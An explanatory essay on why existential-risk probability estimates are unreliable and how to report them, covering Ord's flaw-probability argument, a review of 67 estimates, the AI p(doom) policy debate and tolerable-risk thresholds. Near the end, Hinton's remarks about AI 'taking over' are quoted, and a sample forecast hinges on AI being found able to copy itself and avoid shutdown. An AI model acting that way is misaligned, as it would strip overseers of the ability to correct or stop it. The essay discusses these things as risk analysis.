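A model's answer holds only if the model is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, allow for this with the law of total probability:

P(X) = P(X | sound) P(sound) + P(X | flawed) P(flawed)

X is the catastrophe, and "sound" and "flawed" describe the argument behind the estimate. The flaw could be in the background theory, the model or the arithmetic.

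Suppose the risk of collapse is one in a million according to a model. The forecaster thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is seriously flawed, and that the risk would be 1% in that case. The overall risk is then 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 in 10,000. This is about a hundred times the model's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the model is flawed.

Doubts about a model can also lower a high estimate, but they must be large to lower it much. A simulation like Bologna and Aquino's gives at least a 90% chance of collapse. If there is a 60% chance that the simulation is badly wrong, and the risk in that case is 5%, the overall risk is at least 0.90 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60, or 39%.

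| Model's answer | Chance the model is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 90% | 1% | 5% | 89% |
| 90% | 60% | 5% | 39% |

The second row shows that refining a model so that its estimate falls from one in a million to one in a billion barely changes the combined probability while the chance of a flaw stays at 1%.

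A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also describe a safety analysis of a particle collider at Brookhaven that used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. Even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the argument, which is over a million times the stated risk.

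The Brookhaven argument was flawed because it treated the survival of planets and stars as evidence of safety without allowing for the anthropic shadow. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected this after the collider had been running for five years, and their new limit was even lower, at one in a trillion per year. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme case, in which a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole, a number smaller than any human argument can reliably support.

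Even a large dataset doesn't make an estimate reliable if the estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extends a trend fitted to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to estimate the probability of an attack that kills everyone. The result is 3 in a billion over 50 years, which titotal advises readers not to take seriously. The trend holds over about three orders of magnitude of deaths, and the calculation extends it by another seven.

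The hardest number to choose is the risk if the argument is flawed. A better choice than writing 5% or 50% to mean "don't know" is whatever probability the forecaster would have given without the argument, such as a base rate, because ignorance is not a reason to expect a disaster. In titotal's example, a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption within 50 years, when the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

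Adding an independent argument helps more than refining an existing one. If two independent arguments for safety each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. The safety study for the Large Hadron Collider took roughly this approach. It argued that any black holes should evaporate, and separately that if black holes were stable, those produced by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense old stars. Forecasts of social collapse rarely have such separate support, because forecasters have often read one another's work.

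### A review of 67 published estimates

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 published claims about the probability of 13 kinds of existential hazard. It sorts the methods into four families: purely analytical arguments such as the doomsday argument, models, individual or averaged opinions, and structured group procedures such as the Delphi method. It rates each method on rigour (how well it uses the evidence), handling of uncertainty, accessibility (how easily a small research group could apply it), and the usefulness of its results for policy and communication.

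| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Past frequencies and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
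| Averaged survey answers | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Answers weighted by skill | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

A fault tree traces a failure back through the combinations of events that could cause it, and a Bayesian network also lets those events affect one another's probabilities. Beard and colleagues rated every method low or very low on at least one criterion and concluded that none is best for all purposes. Their ratings are informal judgements, but they help show what a researcher gives up by choosing an easy method.

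The same method can produce very different estimates. Two groups of researchers applied the same simple model to the risk of a pandemic from laboratory work on influenza, and their results differed by a factor of more than ten million. About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

Beard and colleagues mainly complain that researchers keep repeating weak estimates when better ones exist. For example, one widely cited estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt is higher than most others, and many volcanologists consider it pessimistic. Authors also have a reason to hide their doubts, because admitting uncertainty can make them look less credible. titotal describes how one well-known person's 5% estimate can become a whole community's "moderate" view, as others adjust their own answers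 towards it. An average of those answers may mostly reflect that person's guess.

Tonn and Stiefel had earlier suggested giving the results of every method to a panel, whose members would make an overall judgement. Beard and colleagues worried that this would blend different perspectives and introduce new biases. They preferred wider use of structured elicitation, which the Delphi panel on AI risks later adopted.

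Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), replied in a paper that GCRI summarises in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He pointed out that many of the reviewed estimates cover only the chance of an initial event, such as a nuclear war. To estimate the chance of collapse, a forecaster also needs the chance that the event would be severe enough to cause it, which requires research on how survivors would cope.

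Baum also noticed that higher-rated methods tend to be harder to use. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted this trade-off but thought the field could easily improve on both counts. Many published estimates don't explain their reasoning or give a range, though doing both would take little extra work.

### How one in six lost its caveats

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord gave one of the best-known estimates of existential risk, a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years. He considered unaligned AI the largest risk, at 1 in 10, and put engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each.

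Ord meant these figures to show the right order of magnitude, and told readers not to treat them as completely objective or precise. He thought each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI gives a range of about 3% to 30%.

AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) calls Toby Ord's estimate "very rough" in the text but not in the headline. An AI-generated abstract of *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020), an interview by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, changes the forecast to a 1-in-6 chance of "human extinction this century". Ord's figure covers the next 100 years, and it also includes futures in which people survive a permanent collapse or live under a permanent dystopia. If the yearly risk is constant, a 1-in-6 chance over 100 years is equivalent to about 14% over the 80 years to 2100.

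The estimate has also aged. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote the book and the risk from nuclear war had risen. He finished the book well before it was published, so anyone who quotes "one in six" in late 2026 is quoting a judgement about seven years old.

### Whether the numbers should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on these figures. In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with similar past cases, a reliable theory or a record of good judgement. Astronomers, for example, can estimate the risk from asteroids using past impacts and physics. For extinction caused by AI, no past case is close enough and no theory covers both the technology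 and the politics. Skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to forecasting extinction.

The estimates also vary widely. Even after months of discussion in the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction caused by AI still ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48, compared with Ord's factor of three.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a track record would not reveal whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one never reports less than 1%. If the two forecast different sets of ordinary events, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for the logarithmic score to reliably show which is better. Their example makes the test harder than necessary, because only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. If both forecast the same events, all with true probabilities below 1%,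 roughly a thousand forecasts would be enough, but nobody has that many resolved forecasts of events resembling an AI catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds that a government restricting what people may do owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept, and a guess is not enough. Officials may also turn the number back into a vague feeling. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider about a thousand times too high to count as optimistic.

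Geoffrey Hinton agrees that the figures have little basis, though he continues to give one. According to Scribner, he told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

The main reply is that officials can't avoid using a probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned NASA of danger without large statistical trials to support them. NASA still had to decide whether to launch, and doing nothing about AI is also a decision.

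For example, a government might reject a $10 billion measure that would cut the risk of a catastrophe by a tenth. If it values avoiding the catastrophe at $100 trillion, rejecting the measure because of its cost makes sense only if the risk is below 0.1%. The government has in effect relied on a probability, even if nobody wrote it down. Officials therefore need some estimate, but that need doesn't make the available estimates better.

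Very large losses can also make this kind of calculation unreasonable. If extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, even a tiny probability of it would override every other concern, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn against policy made this way. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities people give for AI disaster are far from tiny, but the reliability of those probabilities is in dispute.

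Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus, defends numbers in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* because words hide disagreement. Two people can both call a risk "negligible" when one means 1% and the other means one in a million. Hickman also thinks probabilities help show how people would respond to new evidence. In one example, a sceptic puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack shutting down the US power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand.

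Those three numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk afterwards is already 1 in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. The mistake supports Hickman's case, since nobody could have found it if the sceptic had said only that the risk was negligible and an attack would be worrying.

Uncertainty also makes it harder to dismiss the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but a reader commenting on their essay asked how they could know this if the forecasts are so unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader reasonably added that policies should also work if the risk is high.

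### Asking what risk would be tolerable

Another approach is to first work out how high a risk would have to be to change a decision. A risk researcher quoted by the AI critic Gary Marcus recommends starting with such thresholds, because most people in policy care about p(doom) only to judge what sacrifices it would justify. Baum similarly argues that the size of a risk doesn't matter when an action would reduce it without sacrificing anything.

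Suppose a policy is worthwhile if the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100 is above 1%. The medians from the XPT superforecasters (2.13%), the LEAP experts (5%) and AIRO's models (12.3%) are all above that, so the official doesn't need to choose between them. If the threshold is 4%, the XPT median is below it and the other two are above it, so the decision depends on which source the official uses, and it would be worth paying for better evidence.

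Ord and colleagues did a similar calculation for the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the risk of disaster has to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. The numbers were illustrative, but Ord and colleagues thought that anyone claiming the chance of disaster given a flaw was that low needed to argue for it.

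Economists have asked how much extinction risk would be worth accepting in return for faster growth. In a very simple version, the future is worth V₀ without advanced AI and V₁ with it if all goes well, while extinction is worth zero. The highest tolerable risk p then satisfies

(1 − p) × V₁ = V₀, so p = 1 − V₀/V₁

If AI would make the future 25% better, the highest tolerable risk is 20%. If it would make the future ten times better, the limit is 90%. This limit depends heavily on how much people would gain from becoming far richer.

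Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a fuller model in which a planner acts for all of humanity. If the planner is as averse to risk as they consider realistic, it would pay a great deal to prevent extinction and might prefer not to build transformative AI at all if some risk remained. That preference changes only if wellbeing can keep rising without limit as people get richer, and even then the planner would pay a lot for safety.

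Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. That conclusion holds only if extra spending would reduce the risk. The approach still requires a forecast, because someone has to judge whether the real risk is above the limit. This is easier than estimating the exact risk, particularly when all the credible estimates are on the same side of the limit.

### Reporting an estimate in full

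Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain the process and evidence behind every estimate. Beard and colleagues recommend following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses separate terms for how likely something is and how confident its authors are in that judgement. A 10% estimate based on a century of accident records deserves much more confidence than a 10% guess.

Hinton's often-quoted p(doom) can leave out which outcome it refers to and by what date. Fortune quotes him giving a 10% to 20% chance that AI systems will "take over". In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he gives the same range for AI wiping people out. Both can be accurate, but the two probabilities are equal only if every takeover ends in extinction. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he has also given a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years.

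The table compares these remarks with a complete forecast. The last column is invented, because only Hinton could say what he would put there.

| What to report | Hinton's quoted remarks | A complete version |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Takeover, extinction or catastrophic harm | Global catastrophe caused by AI, including deliberate misuse |
| Threshold | Not given for "catastrophic harm" | At least 10% of the people alive at the start die within five years |
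| Date | None, or within 20 years | The deaths reach 10% by the end of 2046 |
| Condition | Not given | None |
| Method | Gut feeling | Personal judgement after reading LEAP and AIRO |
| Pooling rule | None needed for one person | None needed for one person |
| Estimate and range | 10% to 20% | 15%, probably between 5% and 30% after another month of study |
| Date of the estimate | August 2026 for the latest | December 1, 2026 |
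| What would change it | Not given | Whether testers find by the end of 2028 that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory |

The report should explain what its range means, because ranges can show different things. One person's range might show how far further study could move the estimate. A group's range usually shows how much its members disagree. The report should also say whether the group's headline figure is a mean, a median or something else.

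For the last row, the forecaster should give numbers too. If they see a 20% chance of that test result, and would raise their estimate to 27% if it happened and lower it to 12% if it didn't, the average is 0.20 × 27% + 0.80 × 12%, or 15%, which matches their current estimate, as it should.

"My p(doom) is 10% to 20%" could become: "As of December 1, 2026, I estimate a 15% chance that AI, or people deliberately misusing it, will kill at least 10% of everyone alive within a five-year period ending by December 31, 2046. This is a personal judgement based partly on the LEAP and AIRO forecasts, and it assumes no particular policy. Another month of study could plausibly move it to between 5% and 30%. I think there is a 20% chance that testers will find by the end of 2028 that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. I would raise my estimate to 27% if they did and lower it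 to 12% if they didn't."
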